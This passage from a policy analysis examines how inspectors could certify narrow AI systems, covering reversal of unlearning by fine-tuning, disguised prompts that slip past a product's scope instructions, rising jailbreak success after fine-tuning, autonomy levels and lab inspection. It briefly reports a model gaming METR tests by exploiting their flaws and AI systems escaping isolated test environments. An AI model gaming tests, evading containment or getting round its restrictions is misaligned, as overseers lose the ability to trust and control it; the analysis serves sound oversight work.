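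Inspectors can at least measure how good their test is. A separate team could hide an ability in a copy of another genome model and secretly add that copy to the models being inspected. If the inspectors failed to recover the ability, their clearances of the other models would deserve less trust.

### Abilities a model never learned

An applicant may tell the inspectors that its engineers removed a worrying ability. How far the inspectors can rely on this claim depends on whether the engineers kept the knowledge out of the training data or suppressed it afterwards.

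Suppression fails this test badly. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to a language model that answered 70% of a set of four-choice questions on hazardous biology correctly. The method with the best overall results cut that score to 26%, about the level of guessing. The strongest prompt they tried raised it only to 28%, so an inspector who could only ask questions would have cleared the model, but altering the model itself raised the score to 66%. They also found that state-of-the-art unlearning could easily be undone within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

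*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports the same pattern for another model. Retraining restored the lost knowledge, but prompts, jailbreaks and information supplied in the prompt did not. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), nearly all the suppressed biology knowledge returned after 200 training steps of eight examples each. For some unlearning methods, training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to restore it. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), however, unrelated text had no effect, and restoring all the knowledge took a few related samples. Fine-tuning on biology could also revive suppressed knowledge of hacking. The inspectors should therefore try several kinds of data before they conclude that no suppressed knowledge remains.

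Knowledge that a model never acquired is harder to bring out than knowledge that has been suppressed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The stricter of their filters removed about 8% of the documents without noticeably harming the models' general abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times better than models with suppressed knowledge. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the suppression but had no effect on the filtered models.

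Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from training data word by word instead of by the document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing compute by a factor of about 30.

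These are strong results, but the fine-tuning budgets were small. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the 550 billion in the original training. A test using 1% of the original amount would need 18 times as many tokens as theirs. Their filtered models also answered questions well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, and no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. A certificate based on this experiment would have to state the token budget and exclude any use with a search tool.

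### The closest evidence for a genome model

In the most relevant experiment, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). Removing the viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The difference grew with model size.

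Fine-tuning on the missing viruses then restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size within the first 1.4 billion tokens, compared with 315 billion in the original training. The most expensive recovery, for the largest model, cost less than $80 and took between 1.4 and 2.4 x 10^19 FLOP. That is at most 0.4% of the model's training compute, so a test using 1% of that compute would have found it.

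This is largely consistent with *Deep Ignorance*. Relative to the length of their original training, the protein models resisted fine-tuning for longer than any test of the language models lasted. But it shows that filtering offers little protection against someone who has the removed data, and most virus sequences are public.

Recovery took more compute as the models grew. It took about 4.1 to 4.6 x 10^18 FLOP at 650 million parameters, compared with the figures above at 3 billion. If that trend continued to the genome model's 40 billion parameters, recovery would take very roughly 1 to 5 x 10^20 FLOP. This is a long way to extrapolate from two sizes of a different kind of model, but even the higher figure is 2.5% of the proposed budget.

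So the genome model could pass the test for general capability but fail one within its own field. Its declaration rules out designing viruses, and its developer might have left viruses out of the training data in good faith, as Evo 2's developers did with those that infect animals and plants. The model would still have learned enough about genes in general to learn about viruses with little further training, while a new network would presumably need much more. The inspectors should run the same comparison on the forbidden parts of the declared field, under tight security, and expect the model to have a large head start.

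Refusing every such model would mean refusing most of genomics. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the hazardous data instead. They have some reason to think controlling the data could work, because their models learned little about one family of viruses from data on the others. Their suggestion is another reason to keep an exempted genome model's parameters in custody.

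### Putting a number on "easily"

The earlier summary by Sanders and Casar would have covered a system that can "easily be modified" into a superintelligent one, but it gave no test for "easily". Without a dollar limit, a court would have to choose between the $80 that restored a protein model's knowledge of viruses and the $56,000 for a 1% test of the genome model. Either sum is trivial for a company, but a student could afford the first far more easily than the second.

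A share of the original training compute is the simplest measure but probably the worst, because someone cheating has the same resources for modification whichever model they start from. One per cent of a 10^26 FLOP run is 10^24 FLOP, as much as the MIRI draft allows for an entire new model, while 1% of a small run is almost nothing. A measure in money is closer to what "easily" ordinarily means, but prices fall every year and the cost would not deter a hostile government.

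A fixed number of operations is better, and the obvious choice is the amount needed for the largest modification that somebody could make without the authorities noticing. Under the MIRI draft, that would be at least 10^22 FLOP, the budget in the template claim. The number would not need to fall as methods improve if inspectors used current methods, because the same budget would bring out more each year. A model that passed one year might fail the next, which is a reason for certificates to expire.

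A workable definition would also have to mention data, software and the computation spent on each answer. For example:

> A system can easily be modified to exhibit a capability if a competent engineer, using publicly available data and software, could bring it out with no more than 10^22 FLOP of further training and 10^17 FLOP for each task.

10^17 FLOP is enough for the genome model to make about 400 attempts at a task with a 3,000-letter prompt. The reference to public data matters because Maiwald and colleagues' $80 figure excludes the cost of finding the data. Excluding it is reasonable for proteins but might not be for industrial secrets. The term "competent engineer" will mean less as AI agents take over the work.

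The comparison with a new network belongs in the rule for exemptions, where the question is whether the exempted model gives a cheat an advantage. The definition of what is banned should leave it out, because a system that could be made superintelligent with little further work would be just as dangerous if somebody could also have built it from scratch.

Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, with protective measures starting at capability levels below those that seem dangerous, because somebody will invent improvements that testers have not tried. A legislator could create this buffer by setting the capability ceiling lower than the evidence alone would justify. The size of the buffer would be a guess, so a regulator should be able to change it without new legislation.

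## Narrow products built on general-purpose models

The clinic assistant is easy to modify by almost any definition, because its developer started from a general-purpose model. Many products are built this way. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the most competent AI systems in any field today are general ones, and that developers who want a specialised model typically fine-tune a general one. A regulator who refused every such product would exclude much of the specialised AI now on sale, but accepting them all would exempt the general models inside them.

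How much general ability survives depends on how the developer made the product.

### Instructions and filters

The cheapest way to build a narrow product on a general-purpose model is to write instructions that the model reads before every request. These instructions don't change the model's parameters or capabilities.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models follow such instructions. They gave the models 21 single-purpose roles, including a medical scheduler, and asked them exam questions on unrelated subjects, both in plain form and rewritten by another model to look like part of the job. The largest Qwen-3 model refused 99% of the plain questions but only 29% of the disguised ones. Llama-3.3, with 70 billion parameters, refused 70% of the plain questions and 4% of the disguised ones. Some closed models of the time did much better, and Claude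 Opus 4.1 refused 95% of both kinds. But a flagship model still answered a programming question outside its role when the question was disguised in another way.

A reminder after each request, telling the model to go back to its instructions, raised Llama's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85%, with almost no increase in refusals of legitimate requests. The same reminder raised a Gemma model's refusal rate for legitimate requests from 26% to 63%.

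A developer can also put a separate filter in front of the model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a filter trained only on examples of permitted requests. Such a filter can still let forbidden requests through, and it may wrongly reject requests on some topics or from some groups of users more often than others. In a clinic, for example, it could wrongly reject more requests from patients with unusual complaints.

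An inspector can measure both kinds of error, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends explicitly testing how the product handles out-of-scope requests. But a high refusal rate shows only that the instructions and filter block these requests. To find out whether the underlying model can answer them, the inspector has to delete the instructions, switch off the filter and ask the model the same questions.

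### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, but it can improve the wanted skill without removing the others. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small language models on a collection of medical instructions. One of them, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, became much better at summarising patients' questions. It also became easier to misuse, and on one test set the success rate of prompts designed to get round its safety training rose from 18% to 60%. The medical training apparently weakened the model's refusals but left it able to give the harmful answers.

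An inspector can put the same questions from outside the product's domain to the fine-tuned model and its base model. If the scores are close, the product is still general. If the fine-tuned model scores lower, the inspector still needs the modification test, because further fine-tuning may bring the ability back.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller student network to reproduce a larger teacher's outputs, usually the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. A student that starts from random parameters and sees only consultation notes has little chance to learn contract law, although training on a teacher's output can sometimes pass on hidden traits. But a distilled model may still have broad abilities if the student started as a general model. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which students did better if they had general training first, so an applicant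 has a good technical reason to start with a small general model. The inspector should check the student's starting parameters as well as the teacher's answers.

Training a model from scratch is also difficult. When Sasaki and colleagues trained a network with random parameters on their medical instructions, it never learned basic language and scored almost zero. A distilled clinic assistant would need far more text than a typical set of fine-tuning examples.

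### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

Michaud and colleagues used an artificial task to study a possible reason for this difficulty. A network takes a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether certain positions hold an odd or even number of ones. Four simple versions of the task each use a different set of four positions out of 64. A composite version uses all 16 of those positions.

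The network has to learn which positions matter. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Of 40 networks trained on the simple and composite versions together, 27 learned the composite one, typically within 200 million examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite version alone had learned it after 2 billion examples.

A plausible explanation is that the successful networks first computed the four simple answers and then combined them, which turned a problem with 16 unknown positions into one with four known parts. Networks with two hidden layers, which have room for both steps, learned faster than networks with one.

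If medicine has a similar structure, a model trained only on consultation notes might learn slowly or never become very good, and an honest applicant would need broad data. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. Applicants who claim to need broad data should therefore have to show that their product needs it, for example by training two small models, one with the extra data and one without.

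### Pruning and unlearning

A developer who already has a general model could try to narrow it by pruning. Pruning removes parts of a network, such as individual neurons (its basic computing units), and usually includes some retraining to repair the damage. If each skill had its own neurons, the developer could keep the medical ones and delete the rest.

Michaud and colleagues found that a network's skills are often not neatly separated. They trained small networks on two unrelated families of the odd-or-even task, then removed as many neurons as they could while preserving performance on one family. Some networks lost the ability to do the other family, but others regained part of it after a little retraining. The result depended on the random starting parameters. Extra training on the wanted task, with a penalty that pushed whole groups of parameters towards zero, removed the unwanted skill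 more reliably. In the network they examined in detail, they could no longer recover that skill at any level of pruning.

They also compared pruning with distillation and with training a new network:

- To recognise even handwritten digits with 97% accuracy, pruned networks generally needed fewer training examples at a given size. The other methods could not consistently reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, while pruning could produce smaller networks that did. The original network had 2,400.
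- To predict Python code, they pruned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and retrained it. For a given size and amount of data, it predicted code substantially better than new networks or networks distilled from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Michaud and colleagues describe this result as tentative because they did not tune the training settings for each size.

These comparisons leave out the cost of training the original model, so they apply only to a developer who already has one.

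Choosing which parts to delete made little difference to the model's prediction error. In one Python experiment, researchers removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. After retraining, a model that had lost its least important parts had an error of about 1.300, and one that had lost random parts had an error of 1.301. An inspector can therefore learn very little from the list of deleted neurons about which skills are gone.

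Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned digit and Python models only on the wanted task. Pruning saves data because the smaller network inherits so much from the original, so an inspector would need to know whether it also inherited unwanted skills.

*Exclusive Unlearning* supplies some of the missing measurements for a different method. Sasaki and colleagues had each model write varied text of its own, then trained it to treat every possible next word in such text as equally likely. At the same time they trained it on the medical instructions, combining the two aims as follows:

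total loss = λ × forgetting loss + (1 − λ) × medical loss

Training lowers the total loss, and a higher λ puts more weight on forgetting. The table gives the results for the largest model (7 billion parameters) with λ at 0.6.

| Test | Before | After | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four sets of medical exam questions, average | 51% | 48% | Varies |
| Easy school science | 76% | 48% | 25% |
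| Everyday physical common sense | 77% | 64% | 50% |
| Broad academic exam (MMLU) | 44% | 23% | 25% |
| Mathematics word problems | 71% | 0.4% | About 0% |

An inspector who used only the academic exam and the mathematics problems would conclude that the model had no ability outside medicine, but the easier tests show that it kept some. Sasaki and colleagues think this is partly because some general questions resemble medical ones. Many of the general questions that a smaller model still answered correctly concerned biology or health.

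The forgetting was also shallow. After fine-tuning on 400 general examples, one of these models gave harmful answers to about 40% of the attacks, compared with almost none before. Sasaki and colleagues did not report whether its mathematical ability also returned, but they concluded that their method suppresses abilities instead of erasing them. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that certifying any unlearning is hard because models absorb knowledge through opaque processes.

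Michaud and colleagues raise the question of whether a general model's abilities come from many separate mechanisms or mostly from a single general algorithm. If the mechanisms are separate, a developer could in principle extract a strong medical model and leave the rest behind. But if most abilities depend on one algorithm, a narrow model may never match a general one at difficult work. In that case, a product that performed as well as the best general models would deserve particular suspicion if its developer claimed it was narrow.

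### Regulating the model or the use

Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models are poor targets for regulation because the same model might screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents. Each use raises different concerns, so a rule for the model itself must leave out most of what makes any one use harmful.

Rules based on technical properties also encourage workarounds. Wang and colleagues cite European law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique. Seed producers switched to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and the resulting crops may be as risky or riskier. A ban tied to one training method could fail in the same way.

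The case for regulating the base model is that every product built on it inherits its abilities. If 5,000 products use the same model, an inspector can learn something about all of them by testing it once, while testing each product separately would mostly measure 5,000 sets of instructions. Base models also have few providers, and these providers can change or withhold a model before anyone builds a product on it. Testing the base model would still miss abilities that a product's developer adds later, so inspectors could not rely on it alone.

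Wang and colleagues accept technical rules as a last resort under three conditions: rules about use would be impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and caused by the technology itself, and the benefits of the rule exceed its costs. They mention catastrophic risks, including loss of control over advanced AI, as a possible justification. Supporters of a superintelligence ban will think it meets all three conditions, but sceptics will dispute the second, because Wang and colleagues also want evidence that the harm is plausible.

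Regulators deciding on an exemption from such a ban would do better to assess the base model than the clinic assistant, because the assistant's restrictions are so easy to remove. Inaccurate notes and leaked patient records depend on how clinics use the product, and a medical regulator could check for them separately.

### European rules for companies that modify a model

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to give companies that build on it information about its abilities and limits. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm to things like public health or security. The European Commission uses this indicative criterion:

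compute used for the modification > one third of the original training compute

Suppose the clinic assistant's base model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6.3 x 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 2.1 x 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning with 10^22 FLOP would use less than 0.5% of the threshold.

A company that does not know how much compute the original training took, and cannot estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. For the assistant's base model, the fixed threshold would be 3.3 x 10^22 FLOP, about one-sixtieth of the calculated one, so the company has a good reason to find out the original figure.

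A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. The exception is a model with systemic risk, for which the company takes on all the additional duties that come with that risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The threshold does not apply to the original developer, whose later fine-tuning counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

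The one-third criterion comes from guidelines that the Commission published on 18 July 2025, and it appears unchanged. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, gives the date as 18 July 2026 in an update from that month. The matching day and month suggest a typing error, but the date could refer to a revised text. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a Commission FAQ in which a modifier's duties also depend on its operational control over the resulting system.

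The clinic assistant's developer could have duties under other parts of the act. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company whose modification makes an AI system high-risk may become its provider, even if someone else built the original. It adds that the intended purpose of general-purpose AI can be harder to identify.

The one-third criterion would be a poor test for an exemption, though it makes sense for deciding who should write the documentation. An inspector needs to know how much general ability remains in the model, and the criterion measures only how much compute a company added. Light fine-tuning falls far below the threshold and leaves most of that ability in place. The threshold also rises with the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a company could add up to 3.3 x 10^25 FLOP, roughly ten times the compute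 used for DeepSeek-V3, without meeting the criterion.

### The clinic assistant under three rules

A regulator could treat the clinic assistant in at least three ways. The calculations below assume the base model with 70 billion parameters.

| Rule | Main cost to the applicant | Main risk that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt the product | Testing the instructions and filters | Anyone with the parameters can use the general model |
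| Exempt it only if a supervised host keeps the base model's parameters | Changing the base model and sending patient data to the host | Disguised requests, or misuse by the host |
| Exempt only a distilled model that passes its own tests | Building a new model, probably with worse notes | Abilities learned from the teacher that the tests miss |

Exempting the product would require almost nothing of the applicant. It would probably add little risk from the existing base model, which is already public and which a cheat could download without buying a medical product. But a developer could train a much larger general model in the future and justify it by the note-writing product it planned to sell. If a regulator chose this rule, the exemption should cover only the finished product, not the training of a new base model.

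A supervised host cannot control access to the present base model, because its parameters are published and anyone can keep a copy. The applicant would have to switch to a model with unpublished parameters, then repeat the fine-tuning and the clinical checks. Hospitals would also depend on an outside company to write their notes.

In return, the host could limit how much the model runs. If each consultation involves 6,000 tokens, counting the transcript, the patient's record and the note, it takes about 8.4 x 10^14 FLOP. A group of hospitals with 10,000 consultations a day would need 8.4 x 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 at full speed could perform in less than two and a half hours. A daily limit of 10^19 FLOP would leave some room for busy days. But the spare capacity could still process about 11 million tokens of other work, and users could disguise additional work as consultations, so the host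 would also have to inspect a sample of requests. Hospitals would reasonably want strict limits on who could read those requests.

For the distilled version, suppose the student has 1 billion parameters and learns from 20 billion tokens, following the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. That is about 8 million invented consultations of 2,400 tokens each. Generating them with the base model would take 2.8 x 10^21 FLOP, and training the student would take another 1.2 x 10^20. At 40% of full speed and $4 per chip-hour, the chip time would cost about $8,000, though it could cost more because generating text is usually less efficient than training. The whole project would stay below the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft requires approval.

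The larger drawback would probably be lower quality. In Sasaki and colleagues' study, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 37% on the medical exams before any unlearning, compared with 51% for the 7-billion-parameter model from another family. Writing notes requires less knowledge than passing exams, but a small model could easily mishandle a rare drug or an unusual complaint, and clinicians would have to spend more time correcting its notes.

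The inspector would also need to choose the tests carefully. That small Llama model is general-purpose, but it scored only 31% on the broad academic exam, just above the 29% ceiling in the template claim, compared with 59% on easy school science. At this size, easy questions distinguish a general model from a narrow one much better than hard ones do.

The distilled assistant should have a good chance of passing the modification test. The test's budget of 10^22 FLOP is more than 80 times the compute used to train the assistant. With that much further training, a new network of the same design should almost completely catch up with the assistant, so starting from the assistant would give a cheat very little advantage. The inspector would still have to check the invented consultations for unrelated material, because the general-purpose teacher that wrote them can write about anything.

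Distillation also requires somebody to keep a general model running as the teacher. A regulator could therefore begin with a supervised host and give the applicant, say, two years to produce a distilled version there. If the smaller model's notes were clearly worse for patients, the regulator would have to decide whether the difference justified keeping the general model in service.

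## Checking autonomy and access to tools

A distilled clinic assistant could pass every test of breadth, and a hospital could then connect it to a pharmacy's ordering system and let it run unattended. Its knowledge would not have grown, but its mistakes would now reach patients without anyone reviewing them first. Inspectors therefore have to check what a system can do without a person's approval and what it can access, as well as how many kinds of task it can perform.

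### Which combinations the proposals would exempt

Breadth and autonomy are separate questions, and each of the four combinations has familiar examples.

| | Passive | Autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Narrow** | A protein-structure predictor, which takes a sequence, returns coordinates and stops | A driving system, which steers and brakes for hours without asking anyone |
| **General** | A question-answering model without tools, which discusses any subject but only replies | A general agent, which plans and carries out many kinds of work with a browser and a code editor |

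Autonomy and generality often go together in practice. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of schemes for classifying AI agents, notes that levels of autonomy correlate with levels of generality in one of them. One reason is that scaffolding can make a general model autonomous. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) estimated a 90% chance that general-purpose models would reach a high human level of agency through known techniques, such as software wrappers, and only a 5% chance that they would do so through scale alone.

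The MIRI draft lists self-driving vehicles as a possible exemption, so its technical body could exempt systems anywhere in the top row. The draft's compute ceiling would stop a new general model with or without tools. Aguirre's later scheme in *Keep the Future Human* would apply strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault, only to very capable systems in the bottom-right cell. Systems in the other three cells would not face it, though a driving system would still be subject to existing road rules.

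Whether the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act prohibits a system depends mainly on how broad its capabilities are, so a passive model could be illegal if it were capable enough. But according to MeriTalk (2026), the prohibited capabilities include the ability to subvert shutdown commands, so the Act could also cover a narrow system that was autonomous enough to keep itself running.

People disagree about whether narrow but autonomous systems should be exempt. The case for exempting them is that driving itself brings a car no closer to being able to design a weapon, and that removing its autonomy would remove the reason to build it. The case against is that errors and misuse can have larger effects when nobody approves each action. The same category would also include an autonomous system competent only at improving other AI systems, which supporters of the ban might be especially unwilling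 to exempt.

Aguirre deals with this by suggesting a separate ban on systems that replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or are designed to escape containment. This seems right. An exemption for a narrow autonomous system should depend on what the system acts on, and a system that trains neural networks should not get one. An automated laboratory that designs its own experiments is a harder case, because the same equipment could make a useful enzyme or a toxin.

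### Levels defined by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". It distinguishes five levels by what the user still has to do.

| Level | User's role | What the user still does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for particular steps |
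| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but may be unable to take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, resolves blockages and signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can press an emergency stop |

The level of autonomy is a design decision, so a developer can run the same model at any of the five levels. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which in software depends largely on the available tools. A program that does arithmetic without supervision has high autonomy but very little agency. An inspector needs to know both, because a level 4 agent with access to a bank account may do harm that a level 5 calculator can't.

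Feng and colleagues' definition needs to be stricter before a regulator could use it in a ban, because it allows the user to be another AI system. An agent that sought a second agent's permission for every step would count as closely supervised. For an exemption, only a person's approval should count as supervision.

Approval can also become a formality. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can stop bored users from approving everything, and they point out that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 one if only a single click separates them. An inspector can measure how carefully users check what they approve. In the clinic, for example, the inspector could plant 30 faulty notes among the ordinary drafts and withdraw any that the clinicians missed before they reached a patient's record. If the clinicians caught all 30, the inspector could be 95% confident that they miss fewer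 than about 10% of such errors.

Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation to find an agent's level of autonomy. The tester chooses a pass mark and runs the agent alone. If it passes, it is at level 5. Otherwise, a standby user provides approvals, then advice, then progressively more help until the agent succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level.

Rating an agent's autonomy by how much help it needs to reach a pass mark partly measures its competence. A laboratory agent that orders the wrong DNA fifty times without consulting anyone would need a lot of help to pass, so it would receive a low autonomy level even though it had acted alone. Inspectors should therefore also count how many actions the agent completes before a person approves anything.

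### Reading the code around the model

Running an unfamiliar agent to see what it does can be expensive and risky. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead inspected the scaffolding, which they call orchestration code. They studied applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, and scored each on five attributes.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
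| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | Conversation only | Fixed tools for particular actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and compute | A container that shields the host machine | Access to the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on the number of rounds | No limit |
| Human involvement | Always consults a person | Consults a person about when to stop | Never consults a person |
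| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Some of the scoring is quick. For example, one AutoGen setting determines whether an agent waits for human input always, only when it is about to finish, or never. Three researchers scored ten applications and, by consensus, placed eight in the highest category for actions and seven in the highest category for lack of human involvement.

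The researchers measured their agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement between raters and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions. If raters would agree 40% of the time by chance, they agreed in about 78% of cases overall and 58% for actions. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness for an inspector, who must first establish what an agent can do. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or a second framework, so AutoGen's settings do not show every possible action.

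The settings can mislead in other ways. An agent set to "always" wait for a person may carry on after a delay if the developer has configured an automatic reply. An inspector should not count the person's silence as approval. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes its own five-point scale, which gives a separate level to systems whose actions go ahead after a timeout unless someone intervenes. A container protects the machine it runs on but by default still has access to the internet. One agent may consult the user at every step while it directs several others that consult nobody.

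Inspectors also need to review the code that grants permissions. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that this code keeps an agent's actions within its permissions, and that AI systems wrote some of it. An error in this code could make an honest declaration false.

### Measuring how long a task a system can finish

The levels and the code show how much freedom a developer has given a system, but not how much the system could accomplish if somebody removed the restrictions. The best-known measure of that is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability.

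To estimate it, METR has experts do a set of mostly software tasks and records their times. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, reported a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

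The measure becomes imprecise when a model completes nearly every task, because its horizon could then be almost any length above that of the longest tasks. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and by February, METR (2026) had reported that the best models could complete nearly all of even an expanded set. Small choices in the analysis then matter more, and in March METR described a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests so often that its result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

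METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). One of these tasks required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

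The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a system's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

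Results on real work are lower than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such figures that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap is growing.

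He may well be right about ordinary work, but that should not reassure an inspector much, because someone misusing an exempted system can pick the tasks it does well and discard its failures. A long horizon is good evidence against a claim of narrowness, but a short one is only weak evidence for it, since a driving system would score zero on software tasks despite driving for hours alone. The measure is most useful for a general model inside a restricted product, where it gives some idea of what the restrictions prevent the model from doing.

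### Inspecting a laboratory that orders its own experiments

Suppose a company runs an automated enzyme laboratory. Its software chooses mutations, orders the DNA, directs robots to test the resulting enzymes, and uses the results to plan the next round.

The inspector should first examine the component that plans the experiments. If it is an optimisation program that picks from a fixed list of experiments, the laboratory is narrow and autonomous. If it is a general-purpose language model, the company has built a general agent and is using it for enzyme design, so the inspector should assess it as a general agent.

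For the narrow version, the applicant would list everything the system can do and access, and the inspector would test each entry on the running system. The limits in this example are illustrative.

| What to list | The laboratory's declaration | Test on the running system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | Chooses mutations, orders DNA and runs six robot procedures. Cannot write or run new code. | Request a seventh procedure and confirm that the request fails. |
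| Permissions | One account with a DNA supplier, capped at 96 sequences a week. | Find every password and access key on the machines, and attempt an order of 97. |
| Network routes | The supplier's ordering service and the robots' controller. | Record all traffic leaving the laboratory for a month, and try other addresses from inside. |
| Memory | Measurements from the current project, in a fixed format. | Search the stored files for anything else. |
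| Maximum run length | Ten rounds or 90 days, whichever comes first. | Let a run reach the limit and confirm that it stops. |
| Human approval | A named biologist approves every DNA order. | Leave an order unanswered for a week and confirm that nothing happens. |
| Copies and changes to itself | Cannot start another copy or alter its own code. | Attempt both from the system's own account, and compare hashes of the code before and after. |

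The inspector should send the test orders to a dummy supplier, so that no DNA arrives. The inspector should count every tool on the list, including those the system has never used, since it could still use them. *Recursive Governance* likewise scores risk by the tools an agent has available rather than the ones it has called. The list may be incomplete, so the inspector should also trace each cable, account and access key to see where it leads.

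One biologist cannot approve every movement of a robot arm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk and reversibility of each action. Moving liquid between two tubes hardly needs approval, but ordering DNA does, because the laboratory might use it to make something harmful. The biologist would need 48 minutes to review an order of 96 sequences at 30 seconds each. If the records showed that approving such an order usually took less than one minute, the laboratory would be running at level 5, whatever level it had declared.

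The inspector should make these checks even when nobody suspects the applicant of lying. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI systems under test had reached live networks from supposedly isolated environments, as MeriTalk reported. A laboratory could be similarly wrong about its own connections, so the evidence should come from equipment outside the system as well as from the system's own logs.

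### Changes that leave the model untouched

A system can become more autonomous after certification without any change to its parameters. The clinic assistant's declaration requires a clinician to approve every note. Suppose the hospital updates its records software, and the new version files each draft after ten minutes unless somebody objects. The assistant's weights and code would still match their certified hashes, but it would now be adding notes to patients' records without anyone's approval.

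The enzyme laboratory could change even more if its owner let a general agent from another company submit projects and read the results. The optimisation program would still choose only from its fixed menu, and the biologist would still see every order. But the agent would decide what the laboratory was used for, so the combined system would be a general agent with access to a laboratory. Tests of the laboratory's software alone would not detect this change.

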